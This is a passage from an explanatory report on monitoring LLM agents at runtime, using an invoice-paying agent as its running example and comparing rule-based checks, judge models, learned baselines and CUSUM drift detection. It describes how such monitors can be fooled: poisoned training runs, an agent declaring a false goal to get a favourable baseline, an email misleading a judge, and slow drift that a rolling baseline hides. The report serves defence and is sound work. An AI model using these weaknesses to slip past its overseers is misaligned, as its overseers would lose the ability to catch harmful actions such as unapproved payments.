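| Email to an unknown recipient (workspace) | 39.2% | 10.9% |

These figures are for single rules, so they are lower than the banking and workspace figures for all five rules together. The payee rule cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 legitimate runs but lowered detection by about nine percentage points. That sample is tiny, but the pattern held across models, with the payee rule removing 75 false alarms in 700 legitimate banking runs. It could not add any, because it fires only where the general rule already would.

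The improvement is smaller for the full set of rules, because a legitimate run that no longer triggers the payment rule may still trigger another. With both specific rules, the share of legitimate runs flagged across all four groups and many models fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection barely changed (69.9% to 69.4%).

A rule about known accounts would suit the invoice agent better than you would expect from these numbers, because the company has a supplier file and doesn't need to rely on what appears in a single run. The rule would still stop each new supplier's first invoice, which is a reasonable time for a person to check.

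### AgentSpec and rules written by models

Companies also need a practical way to attach rules to an agent. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. One of their examples asks the user to confirm a transfer unless the recipient is a family member. A version for the invoice agent might be:

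```
rule @check_payee
trigger send_payment
check !account_in_supplier_file
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Besides asking a person, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or prompt the model to reconsider. The conditions are ordinary program functions, so someone still has to write the code that looks up the account, and to keep the supplier file correct.

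With hand-written rules, AgentSpec reduced hazardous outcomes for simulated household robots to zero in all ten categories tested. Without AgentSpec, the robot had carried out 78.57% of the dangerous instructions in one category, breaking and dropping things. The share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. For programs written by a coding agent, checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds, compared with an average run of 25 seconds.

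The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. The results show that rules can stop hazards people have already described, but give little evidence about new ones. Some rules were also too broad. In one category, "unsafe deserialization", the rules flagged all 24 programs the agent tried to run, though the researchers judged every one harmless.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules from a tenth of the examples and tested them on the rest. For code, the rules caught 87.26% of risky cases. They often missed sensitive files that the examples had not named, even when similar files were listed. For household robots, precision was 95.56% but recall was only 70.96%. One rule banned pouring liquids, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. Newer models would probably write better rules, but a person should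 still test the rules on cases that the examples don't include.

### A policy in plain language

Some expectations are hard to write as formulas. The company might want the agent to "refer unusual invoices to a person" or "not promise suppliers early payment". The company can write these as ordinary sentences and have a judge model check each trace against them. This is the quickest baseline to write, and it can check what emails mean, which rules about tool calls miss.

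Judge models make many errors, however. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses to the same kinds of task, one good and one bad in each pair. The bad responses included insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and attempts to game an evaluation. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others also had to quote evidence whenever they found misbehaviour. These are the results for four of the models:

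| Judge model | Bad responses missed: verdict only | Good responses flagged: verdict only | Bad responses missed: with evidence | Good responses flagged: with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses for all four but greatly increased false alarms for three of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a judge told to provide evidence overinterprets suspicious-looking text. Across all 22 models, those with fewer misses tended to flag more good responses (correlation −0.54). If a judge of the invoice agent had Gemini-2.5-Flash's error rates when not asked for evidence, it would raise about 3,600 false alarms a day and miss one or two of the ten bad runs.

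These numbers are only a rough guide to policy monitoring. The judges looked for "misbehavior" in general, without a written policy, and the tasks were mostly answering questions, writing code and reasoning. The researchers also favoured cheap models, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Studies in which judges did receive a policy found similar problems. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge checked 207 cases against four policies that required interpretation. It found violations in 77% of the cases, whereas human reviewers found them in 20%. It missed only 4 of the 42 real violations but wrongly flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases (73%). *CompliBench* (2026) tested judges on customer conversations. They were too harsh on compliant replies and also missed real violations, mainly because they misjudged when a guideline applied. A judge checking the invoice agent would make a comparable error if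 it applied the €10,000 limit to a payment that a person had already approved.

Unclear policies are part of the difficulty. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several evaluators with human labels on customer-service runs. On policy compliance, their agreement with the labels ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that calling every run compliant would have scored. An evaluator could score below 0.688 and still be more useful than a monitor that calls everything compliant, because such a monitor never raises an alarm. But the best evaluator's score fell to 0.460 when it received the policy document, and the human annotators agreed with one another in only 65% to 74% of cases.

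Rewording a policy can change an LLM judge's verdict even when the policy's meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a run in which an agent republished copyrighted health information. Under the original policy, a DeepSeek judge classified the run as safe in all three attempts. When the researchers reworded the policy so that an exception about authorisation came first, the judge classified the same run as unsafe. A company that edits its policy should therefore rerun the judge on old traces with known verdicts, as it would after changing the judge model.

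*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends turning each clause into a condition that a program can check against individual events, and keeping the parts that need interpretation separate. "Refer unusual invoices" could become three such conditions: the account is new, the amount is more than twice the supplier's previous maximum, or the invoice has no purchase order. The judge would then need to assess only the remaining questions, such as whether the invoice describes the same goods as the order.

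### Combining several kinds of rule

A company can combine several ways of writing its baseline. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proposes AgenticRV, a system that passes the same events to several monitors and combines their verdicts. Each monitor receives only the information it needs and can use its own kind of rule.

In the main test, an agent responding to computer incidents needed a recent approval and a recent backup before making repairs. Its reports had to contain no secrets and go only to permitted addresses. A temporal-logic monitor checked the approvals and backups, and blocked reports that another program had labelled secret. A second monitor checked the contents and addresses of the reports. Each monitor alone let through two of the six unsafe requests, but together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones.

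This small test used scripted actions and requirements chosen to need both monitors, so it does not show how often combining them would help in practice. In a second test, Ferrando removed the incident identifiers from what the temporal monitor received, and an approval for incident A then let the agent send a report about incident B. The invoice agent would have the same problem if its monitor received approvals without invoice numbers.

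*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) divides each policy clause into parts about place, time and the meaning of text. In one example, an agent plans a medical flight that may carry only medical supplies. The cargo field looks harmless, but the written description mentions ammunition. To stop the flight, the monitor has to combine that text with the aircraft's protected status and its route. In the simulations, checking all three parts stopped every attack with no false alarms observed, while checking only one or two let a substantial share of attacks succeed. As with Ferrando's test, the researchers designed the scenarios to need several kinds of check.

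Combining monitors also combines their false alarms if any one of them can stop a payment. A judge model that wrongly flags a third of good runs would block those runs' payments, however precise the payment rules are. The company could let firm rules block payments and use the judge only to choose runs for later review. The judge should never be able to allow a payment that fails a rule, since an attacker's email might mislead it into reporting an approval that doesn't exist.

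### How much written rules can cover

Written rules need no past runs, so a company that has just started using an agent can apply them from the first day. They are easy to audit, because an alarm can show which rule was broken and by which events, and an accountant can check whether the rule is right. Checking the same events against the same rule also gives the same result every time. When Kekatos and colleagues checked the STAC chains with four programs, including one whose algorithm has a computer-checked proof of correctness, all four flagged the same 347 chains. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since even at the slowest rate they measured for MonPoly, about 52,000 events a second, checking 5 million events would take under two minutes.

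The case against relying on such rules is that nobody can list every way an agent might go wrong. In the same study, 136 STAC chains ended in actions that none of the five classes covered, such as editing spam rules or changing a calendar. The researchers could add rules for these, but new tools or a new attacker would expose other gaps. Training a judge on known violations doesn't solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to detect insecure code, its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of attempts to game coding tasks.

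A company can narrow the gap by listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. The invoice agent needs only a dozen or so tools, so the gateway could refuse every other call. It could also refuse any payment that lacks a matching approval or goes to an unknown account. This blocks many actions that nobody foresaw, but it is less practical for an agent that writes its own programs, because the list would have to allow almost anything.

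Even a strict list of permitted actions allows harmful combinations of them, such as paying 2,000 invoices before they are due, all on one day. The company could write a rule against this after it first happens, but to have a chance of noticing it sooner, it would need to know how many invoices the agent normally pays and how early. MI9 combines its state machines with baselines learned from past behaviour for much the same reason.

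## Learning the expected behaviour from past runs

A monitor can learn from past runs how many invoices the agent normally pays and how early, without anyone writing a rule about early payments. Suppose that over the last 60 working days, the number of invoices the agent paid more than a week early averaged 40 a day, with a standard deviation of 15. A day with 70 such payments is only two standard deviations above the average and could be due to chance. If the alarm is set at four standard deviations, the monitor raises it at the hundredth early payment, when 1,900 of the 2,000 are still to come.

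Learning from good runs also reduces the need for examples of bad ones, which are hard to get. *TrajAD* (2026) reports a lack of datasets that contrast normal runs with anomalous ones. A company with a new agent may have thousands of good invoices but no confirmed cases of fraud.

The procedure has five steps: choose trusted runs, group them by task or goal, extract features, fit a model of normal behaviour, and score new runs by how much they differ from it.

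### Choosing trusted runs

*Trusted runs* are past runs that someone has confirmed as good. Confirming a run of the invoice agent requires some evidence from outside the trace. Someone checks that the bank statement shows only one payment and that the supplier hasn't complained, and an auditor may also check the papers. Complaints can take weeks to arrive, so trusted runs are always somewhat out of date.

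If the company skips this step and uses all 10,000 runs from one day, about ten bad runs enter the baseline. A model that counts frequencies still treats a step that occurred in ten of 10,000 runs as rare, but one that lists every step in the baseline treats it as normal. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) drop any transition between two actions that occurs only once in the training runs, unless the agent had no other way to continue. This rule removes one-off digressions but would keep a fraud that had succeeded ten times.

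Frequent faults in the past runs, such as the agent routinely skipping a check for duplicates, do more damage than rare ones, because any model learned from those runs will include them as normal behaviour. An attacker could also corrupt the baseline by sending misleading invoices while the company is collecting its training runs.

### Grouping runs by task

If a single baseline covers all of the agent's invoices, a €14,200 payment that nobody approved looks ordinary, because about 90% of runs go from matching to payment without involving a person. A separate baseline for invoices above the €10,000 limit would flag the payment, because every trusted run in that group contains an approval.

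The more tasks differ, the more they need separate baselines. When Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one collection of tasks through a model learned from another, at most 51% of the steps fit the model on average, compared with at least 99.7% for new runs from the collection it was learned from.

Splitting the runs too finely leaves too few in each group. If the company kept a separate baseline for each of its 2,000 suppliers, it would collect an average of five runs a day per supplier, and far fewer for the small ones.

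### Choosing what to measure

| Feature | Example for the invoice agent | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | Share of calls that look up records, pay or send email | The agent asks suppliers for data it used to look up |
| Order | Which step follows which | Payment before matching |
| Arguments | Amount compared with the supplier's earlier invoices; source of the account number | An inflated invoice or a changed account |
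| Volume | Payments per day; days before the due date | 2,000 early payments |

Volume describes a day or a week, so a monitor that scores each run by itself will miss the early payments whatever else it measures. (A company that can read the model's internal activations could also measure how far they have moved from normal, but traces don't contain them.)

Checking many features can cause many false alarms. If a monitor checks 200 independent features and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking abnormal in a good run, about 18% of good runs will look abnormal on at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

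### How many runs are enough

A model of which step follows which raises a false alarm whenever a good run contains a transition that the training runs happened to lack. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs make such gaps unlikely. If a transition occurs in a share *p* of all runs, the chance that *N* runs all lack it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−*Np*). With *r* transitions, each at least that common, the chance of missing any of them is at most *r* times as large. To keep it below δ, the company needs

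N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

For SWE-agent, which repairs software, they set *r* = 51, *p* = 1% and δ = 5%, which gives 693 runs. If the invoice agent has 50 legitimate transitions and the rarest occurs in one run in a thousand, it needs 6,908 runs, which it completes in less than a day. A firm with 50 invoices a day would need 138 days to collect that many.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the mix of work stays the same. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between runs raised the number of runs needed by about 11% on average. Seasonal work is a bigger problem for the invoice agent. A month of data contains 300,000 runs but probably no invoice for a yearly insurance premium. The company has to add such events by hand or accept an alarm the first time each one occurs.

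### Comparing frequencies

The simplest models record how often the agent does each thing. Suppose 60% of the invoice agent's tool calls look up records, 30% send payments and 10% send emails. This week the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures the difference between two such distributions, P and Q, by comparing each with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

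M is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The sum for the old shares is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.058. For the new shares it is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.047. Payments add nothing because their share has not changed. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, about 0.052 bits. It can range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

Whether a divergence of 0.052 is large depends on the number of calls. Over a week of the agent's work, chance would produce a far smaller value. In a single run of seven calls, chance alone produces about 0.05 on average, so 0.052 would not be evidence of unusual behaviour. The divergence is therefore better suited to comparing days or weeks than single runs.

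The measure also ignores how much a change matters to the company. If the share of invoices that the agent refers to a person fell from 10% to 2%, the divergence would be only 0.022 bits, less than half the value for the extra emails, though the company would probably worry more about the drop in referrals. The measure ignores the order of actions too, so the divergence would be zero for an agent that paid first and matched the documents afterwards.

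### Estimating the risk ahead

A model of transitions between states can account for the order of events and predict what may happen later in a run. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses one to estimate the chance that a run will reach an unsafe state. Experts first define yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts label some states unsafe. The program counts how often the agent moves from each state to each other state. In one example, the agent switched the stove on in 31 of 184 steps from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", a probability of 16.85%.

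The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. For the invoice agent, a small chain might look like this:

| Current state | Next state and probability |
|---|---|
| Documents matched | Approved (95%), approval request failed (5%) |
| Approval request failed | Documents matched, to try again (60%), approved (30%), paid without approval (10%) |

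Let *u* be the chance of eventually reaching an unapproved payment from "documents matched", and *f* the chance of reaching one from "approval request failed". Then *u* = 0.05*f* and *f* = 0.10 + 0.60*u*. Solving these gives *u* ≈ 0.5% and *f* ≈ 10.3%. A monitor that intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below 90% would act as soon as the request failed, before the agent had broken any rule.

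Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and relatively weak model. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions so the agent could change its plan.

| Monitor's response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
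| Stop if below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent made it safe mainly by preventing it from finishing its tasks. The warning kept about 80% of the completed tasks and removed about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes, so it seems much better for most uses.

In simulated driving, the monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios before it happened. The driver combined neural networks with hand-written control logic and used no language model. At the 70% threshold, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised false alarms in all the safe scenarios. At 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 30%, there were no false alarms, and warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

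The method would be harder to apply to the invoice agent, because it can learn the route to an unsafe state only from runs that go near one. The experiments used 30 traces per task, with an agent that failed often. If 0.1% of invoice runs are bad, there is a 97% chance that a sample of 30 contains none. To account for missing transitions, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to each transition that the experts consider possible. If the agent passed through a state 30 times and could move from it to three others, a transition that never occurred would get a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, which is thirty times the actual share of bad runs.

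More data would help, but the researchers calculate that it would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces per household task to be 95% sure that the estimated probabilities are within ten percentage points of the truth. Even that precision would be of little use for an event that occurs in one run in a thousand.

The experts' choice of states also matters. In the example chain, an agent whose approval request has failed five times is in the same state as one whose request has failed once, although the first agent may be much closer to giving up on approval. Cho and colleagues retested ProbGuard without expert conditions, using the agent's last action as the state. On five collections of runs, its average AUROC for predicting failure was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for their own method. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad run above a random good one, so 0.5 is equivalent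 to guessing. ProbGuard was not designed for the tasks in this test, but the result suggests that much of its performance depends on the experts' conditions.

### Learning structure and meaning

Transitions between tools don't show whether the steps make sense together. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for this, using only the tool calls and results that a gateway can record.

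The main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The program first sorts the tools into *levels* by how early they appear in past runs. The tool that fetches symptom keywords is at the top, the one that recommends departments is below it, and the tools for individual departments share the lowest level, where their order doesn't matter. The program then splits each run into *execution units*, which are paths down through the levels. A run that visits orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department, so a new combination of familiar visits does not look abnormal.

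Next, a language model summarises the conditions under which each kind of unit occurs, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". When a new run arrives, a structural check tests whether its units have occurred before. If they have, a semantic check uses a language model to judge whether the conditions fit. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run passes the structural check but fails the semantic one.

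Liu and colleagues built two test scenarios, the clinic and a procurement agent that submits purchase requests. Each has 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones, half with an unfamiliar order of steps and half with a familiar order but the wrong meaning. These are the results with the best of five language models in each scenario:

| | Clinic | Procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96.3% | 93.3% |
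| Precision | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.936 |
| False-alarm rate (implied by the other scores) | About 3% | About 6% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The paper's introduction gives the scores as 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for procurement, the reverse of its detailed results. The structure matters most, since removing the levels lowered F1 in the clinic scenario from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the learned conditions lowered it to 0.908.

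The precision is high because about half the runs in the test set were bad. At the procurement scenario's error rates, the invoice agent's monitor would raise about 600 false alarms and nine true ones a day, a precision of 1.5%.

In procurement, the semantic check was weaker than the structural check. The structural check caught all 150 runs with steps in an unfamiliar order. In the semantic check, the best language models missed 20 of the 150 runs with the wrong meaning, and the weakest, Gemma-3-27B, missed 86. An invoice fraud would more likely involve a wrong meaning than an unfamiliar order of steps.

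The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's system for finding software vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of 140 runs in which testers had tampered with the sequence of steps, for example by making the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for this test. The agents in all three settings followed fairly fixed workflows, so an agent that chooses its own steps would probably cause more false alarms.

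This design is particularly vulnerable to bad training runs. Suppose one run in the training set goes from matching to payment without approval. Payment then appears as early as approval normally does, so the program puts both on the same level and accepts "match, then pay" as a normal unit. Later good runs can't correct this, because TraceAegis never removes a relation it has learned. Only the semantic check could then catch the next unapproved payment.

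### A baseline for each goal

The MI9 framework of Wang and colleagues learns a separate baseline for each goal the agent pursues. It compares event types, tools and sequences with the baseline using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For quantities such as response times, it uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one sample tend to be higher than in another. An agent's behaviour can be expected to change when its goal does, but if the goal remains "monitor trading thresholds" and the agent sends fewer and fewer alerts, MI9 treats the change as suspicious.

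An agent could declare a false goal to get a baseline that suits it. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues' MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the declared change fits the agent's behaviour and the outside context, and it keeps monitoring for manipulation of the goal.

This would catch an agent that declares one goal and behaves as if it had another. It works less well when the agent's behaviour fits the false goal. If the invoice agent declared that it was clearing invoices before a holiday and then paid 2,000 of them early, its actions would match its declared goal, and only outside context could show that nobody had asked for this. A safer design takes the goal from a record that the agent can't write to, such as the type of invoice in the accounting system.

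MI9's reported detection rate of 99.81% is weak evidence that its learned baselines work. Google's Gemini models wrote the test scenarios and logs and also calculated the scores. The scores cover the whole framework, and Wang and colleagues report no separate result for the learned baselines. The labelled attack types, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, don't include gradual drift.

MI9's "false positive rate" is also hard to interpret. It is the share of detections that were false, and the published value is 0.0121, in a row labelled as a percentage. If the value is actually a fraction, 1.2% of detections were false. Of the 1,033 scenarios, 362 were benign. If each of the other 671 produced one detection, there were about eight false alarms. If all eight occurred in benign scenarios, the false positive rate in the usual sense, which is the share of benign scenarios that raise a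 false alarm, would be 2.3%. At that rate, the invoice agent would raise about 230 false alarms a day. If the value is a percentage, the rate would be a hundred times lower.

### How much labelled failures help

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, suggests that learning from good behaviour alone has clear limits. It tested 25 detectors on teams of agents that solved escape-room puzzles, where a program could check each step against the correct answer. About 20% of the 17,180 steps were wrong.

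The best detector that learned only from correct steps had an AUROC of 0.70, and another such detector scored 0.42, worse than guessing. The best AUROC was 0.80 when detectors could also learn from a small share of labelled errors (5%), and 0.88 when they had labels for all the training steps. Choosing the wrong puzzle to work on next was the hardest error to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51, perhaps because each such step looks reasonable by itself.

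These were wrong answers to puzzles, and fraud might leave clearer signs. Still, the results are a good reason for a company to label every bad run it finds and use it in training. But the labelled examples have to resemble real work. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and had a false-alarm rate of 66.7% on benign data.

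Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern. A run's fit to their learned model of transitions predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), because failed runs mostly used the same transitions as successful ones, but in different proportions. A classifier trained on labelled failures, using features such as error rates and message lengths in each state, reached an AUROC of up to 0.94.

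### What vendors offer

Cloud companies now sell learned baselines as a service. The descriptions here come from two vendors' own documents, neither of which gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises customers to collect two to four weeks of data for each agent. The suggested measures include the number of reasoning steps, how often the agent uses each tool, how often it refers work to people, and how many tasks it completes. AWS's monitoring product then learns a normal range for each measure and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. AWS recommends having a person review unusual behaviour, but escalating security-relevant anomalies directly.

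Two to four weeks of runs is plenty for learning the invoice agent's daily work, but may include only one month-end. That period may also be too short to confirm that the runs were good, since a supplier might not chase a missing payment for a month or more.

Google's service, Agent Anomaly Detection, was in private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, simple statistical and machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer analyses those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls. Analysing only the unusual sessions in depth saves computation, but a bad run that looks statistically normal never reaches the later layers.

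*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has listed the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual. Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic, so a company could count false alarms before switching a detector on.

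The service analyses logs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it could only report a fraudulent payment, not block it. A company would still need rules in the gateway to block such payments.

### Agents with no history

A new agent has no runs to learn from, and Google's service can't enrol an agent that hasn't produced data. MI9 would start with a baseline from an agent with similar goals, if one exists. Otherwise it would use cautious thresholds and general anomaly detection, and refine the thresholds as data accumulates.

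Reusing a baseline works best when the tasks and tools are the same. In customer-service tests, Cho and colleagues trained failure predictors on runs by one language model and applied them to runs by another. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.88 when the model stayed the same. Their transition models fitted runs from other collections poorly, so reusing a baseline across different tasks looks much less promising.

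The company could also let the agent prepare payments for the first few weeks while a person checks and sends each one. This would give the company a trusted run for every approval and a labelled failure for every correction. Checking all 10,000 invoices a day would take a large staff, so the agent might start with a few hundred. Meanwhile, the company could log the learned baseline's alarms without acting on them until it knew how often the baseline was wrong.

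### When to update the baseline

A fixed baseline becomes less accurate as the work changes. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It recommends rolling updates, with weekly windows for agents that still change often and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

But a rolling baseline can hide a gradual change the company wants to detect, because the baseline shifts along with the behaviour. Suppose the share of invoices referred to people falls by one percentage point a month, from 10% to 2%. The divergence from the previous month never exceeds 0.001 bits, while the divergence from a baseline frozen at the start reaches 0.022 bits. The company should therefore keep both baselines, using the rolling one to detect sudden changes and the frozen one to detect slow ones.

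An approved update to the language model is a natural time to replace the frozen baseline, though parts of the old baseline may still be valid. Cho and colleagues found that one model of permitted transitions perfectly fitted customer-service runs by four different language models, presumably because the tools and tasks determined the order of steps. The frequencies are more likely to need relearning. The finding also means that a baseline of transitions might not reveal an unapproved change of language model.

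A person should approve each replacement, record the reason, and check that the new training runs are good. Often only part of the baseline needs to change. After buying the business in Poland, the company could add a group for Polish invoices and leave the baselines for its other invoices unchanged.

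## Detecting gradual change across many runs

The company can compare new runs with a frozen baseline, but it still has to decide when a difference is too large to be chance. Suppose the share of invoices that the agent refers to a person falls from 10% to 5%. No single run shows the change, because nine in ten good runs had no referral even before it.

At 10,000 invoices a day, a fall from 1,000 referrals to 500 would be obvious from the daily count the same day, because the number of referrals varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 30. Smaller changes are harder to detect, and so are changes at smaller firms. A firm with 50 invoices a day expects five referrals, with a standard deviation of about two. If it set its alarm at three standard deviations below the average, the alarm could never go off, because even a day with no referrals is only 2.4 standard deviations below.

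### Why a daily significance test goes wrong

The company could run an ordinary significance test on each day's runs separately, with the usual 5% threshold. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 51% after 14 days and 95% after 60.

Repeatedly testing all the runs collected so far, instead of each day's runs, still produces too many false alarms. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) studied A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a website and often watch the results as they arrive. In simulations where the two versions did not differ, stopping at the first result below the threshold more than doubled the false-alarm rate by 10,000 observations. If a test could run forever, it would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

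A stricter threshold only delays the false alarm. Repeated testing also makes reported results hard to interpret. If a vendor reports "significant drift (p = 0.03)", the buyer needs to know how many times the vendor tested. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) warns that the data alone may not reveal the number of tests.

### CUSUM

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence over from one run to the next. For each run, the monitor compares how likely the result would be at the new rate (5%) and at the old rate (10%), and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

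- a referral adds ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.693
- any other run adds ln(0.95/0.90) = +0.054

If the sum falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. If the sum reaches a threshold *h*, the monitor raises an alarm.

Each referral cancels the gains from about 13 other runs. The old rate averages only nine other runs per referral, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. The new rate averages 19, so the sum rises by an average of 0.05 × (−0.693) + 0.95 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0167 per run.

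The *average run length* is the average number of runs before a false alarm when nothing has changed. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), it is at least e^*h* for CUSUM. To guarantee an average of 1,000 runs, the company therefore sets *h* to ln(1,000) ≈ 6.91. The delay after a real change is roughly *h* divided by the average gain per run, or 6.91/0.0167 ≈ 410 runs. If the invoices arrive evenly around the clock, three possible thresholds compare as follows:

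| Threshold | Guaranteed average run length | Delay in detecting a fall to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ln(1,000) ≈ 6.91 | 1,000 runs (2.4 hours) | About 410 runs (1 hour) |
| ln(300,000) ≈ 12.61 | 300,000 runs (30 days) | About 755 runs (1.8 hours) |
| ln(3,650,000) ≈ 15.11 | 3,650,000 runs (1 year) | About 900 runs (2.2 hours) |

Making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. Raising the average run length from 1,000 runs to 300,000 makes false alarms up to 300 times rarer but less than doubles the delay. If the company watches 20 measures instead of one, it can keep the total number of false alarms the same by making each measure's average run length 20 times longer, which adds only about 180 runs to the delay in this example. The firm with 50 invoices a day would wait about 15 days for 755 runs, but it would at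 least detect the change.

No other method can do much better under the same assumptions. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved a lower limit on the worst-case delay, which Itkin (2026) explains in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. Each run after the change supplies only 0.0167 units of evidence on average here, and an average run length of 300,000 requires 12.61 units. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that no method has the shortest delay for every possible time of the change.

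A false alarm can come well before the average run length, because the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution (*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* gives the theory). With an average of 300,000 runs and 10,000 runs a day, there is about a 3% chance of a false alarm on the first day and a 63% chance within 30 days.

#### What CUSUM assumes

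These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the company knows both rates. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that independence is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops. The invoice agent's runs could be dependent simply because similar invoices arrive together. If one supplier sends 234 small invoices in a row and none needs a referral, the sum climbs from zero past 12.61 and the monitor raises a false alarm. If the runs were independent, with a steady referral rate of 10%, 234 in a row without a referral would almost never occur. The company could run a separate CUSUM for each size of invoice, or test different thresholds on past months and choose one that gives few enough false alarms.

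The new rate that a CUSUM is designed to detect also affects how quickly it responds to smaller changes. If it is designed for a fall to 5%, its sum rises on average only when the true share is below about 7.2%. If the share fell to 8% and stayed there, the sum would keep returning to zero, and the monitor might not raise an alarm for a long time. A CUSUM designed for a fall to 9% would detect that change in about 22,000 runs, or just over two days, but it would also react to minor changes in the mix of invoices. The company should design the CUSUM for the smallest change it would want to investigate.

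With more complicated data, a wrong model of normal behaviour can cause long delays. Itkin tried to detect when a language model starts to make things up, using 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word). For an average run length of 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed the measurements were independent and followed bell curves took 41 tokens. A neural network that learned what to add to the sum at each step detected fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect those.

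#### A moving average as an alternative

An *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, needs no assumption about the new rate. The monitor updates it daily as

*z* = λ × today's share + (1 − λ) × yesterday's *z*

With λ = 0.1, today's share gets a weight of 10%, and older days count less and less. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) recommends the method for small, gradual shifts and suggests setting the limits by simulation if the data don't follow a simple model.

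For the firm with 50 invoices a day, averaging reduces the standard deviation from 4.2 percentage points to just under one. An alarm set at three standard deviations then triggers when the moving average falls by 2.9 points. If the true share dropped from 10% to 5%, the average would fall that far in about nine days, even though no single day's share could trigger an alarm.

### Monitoring as betting

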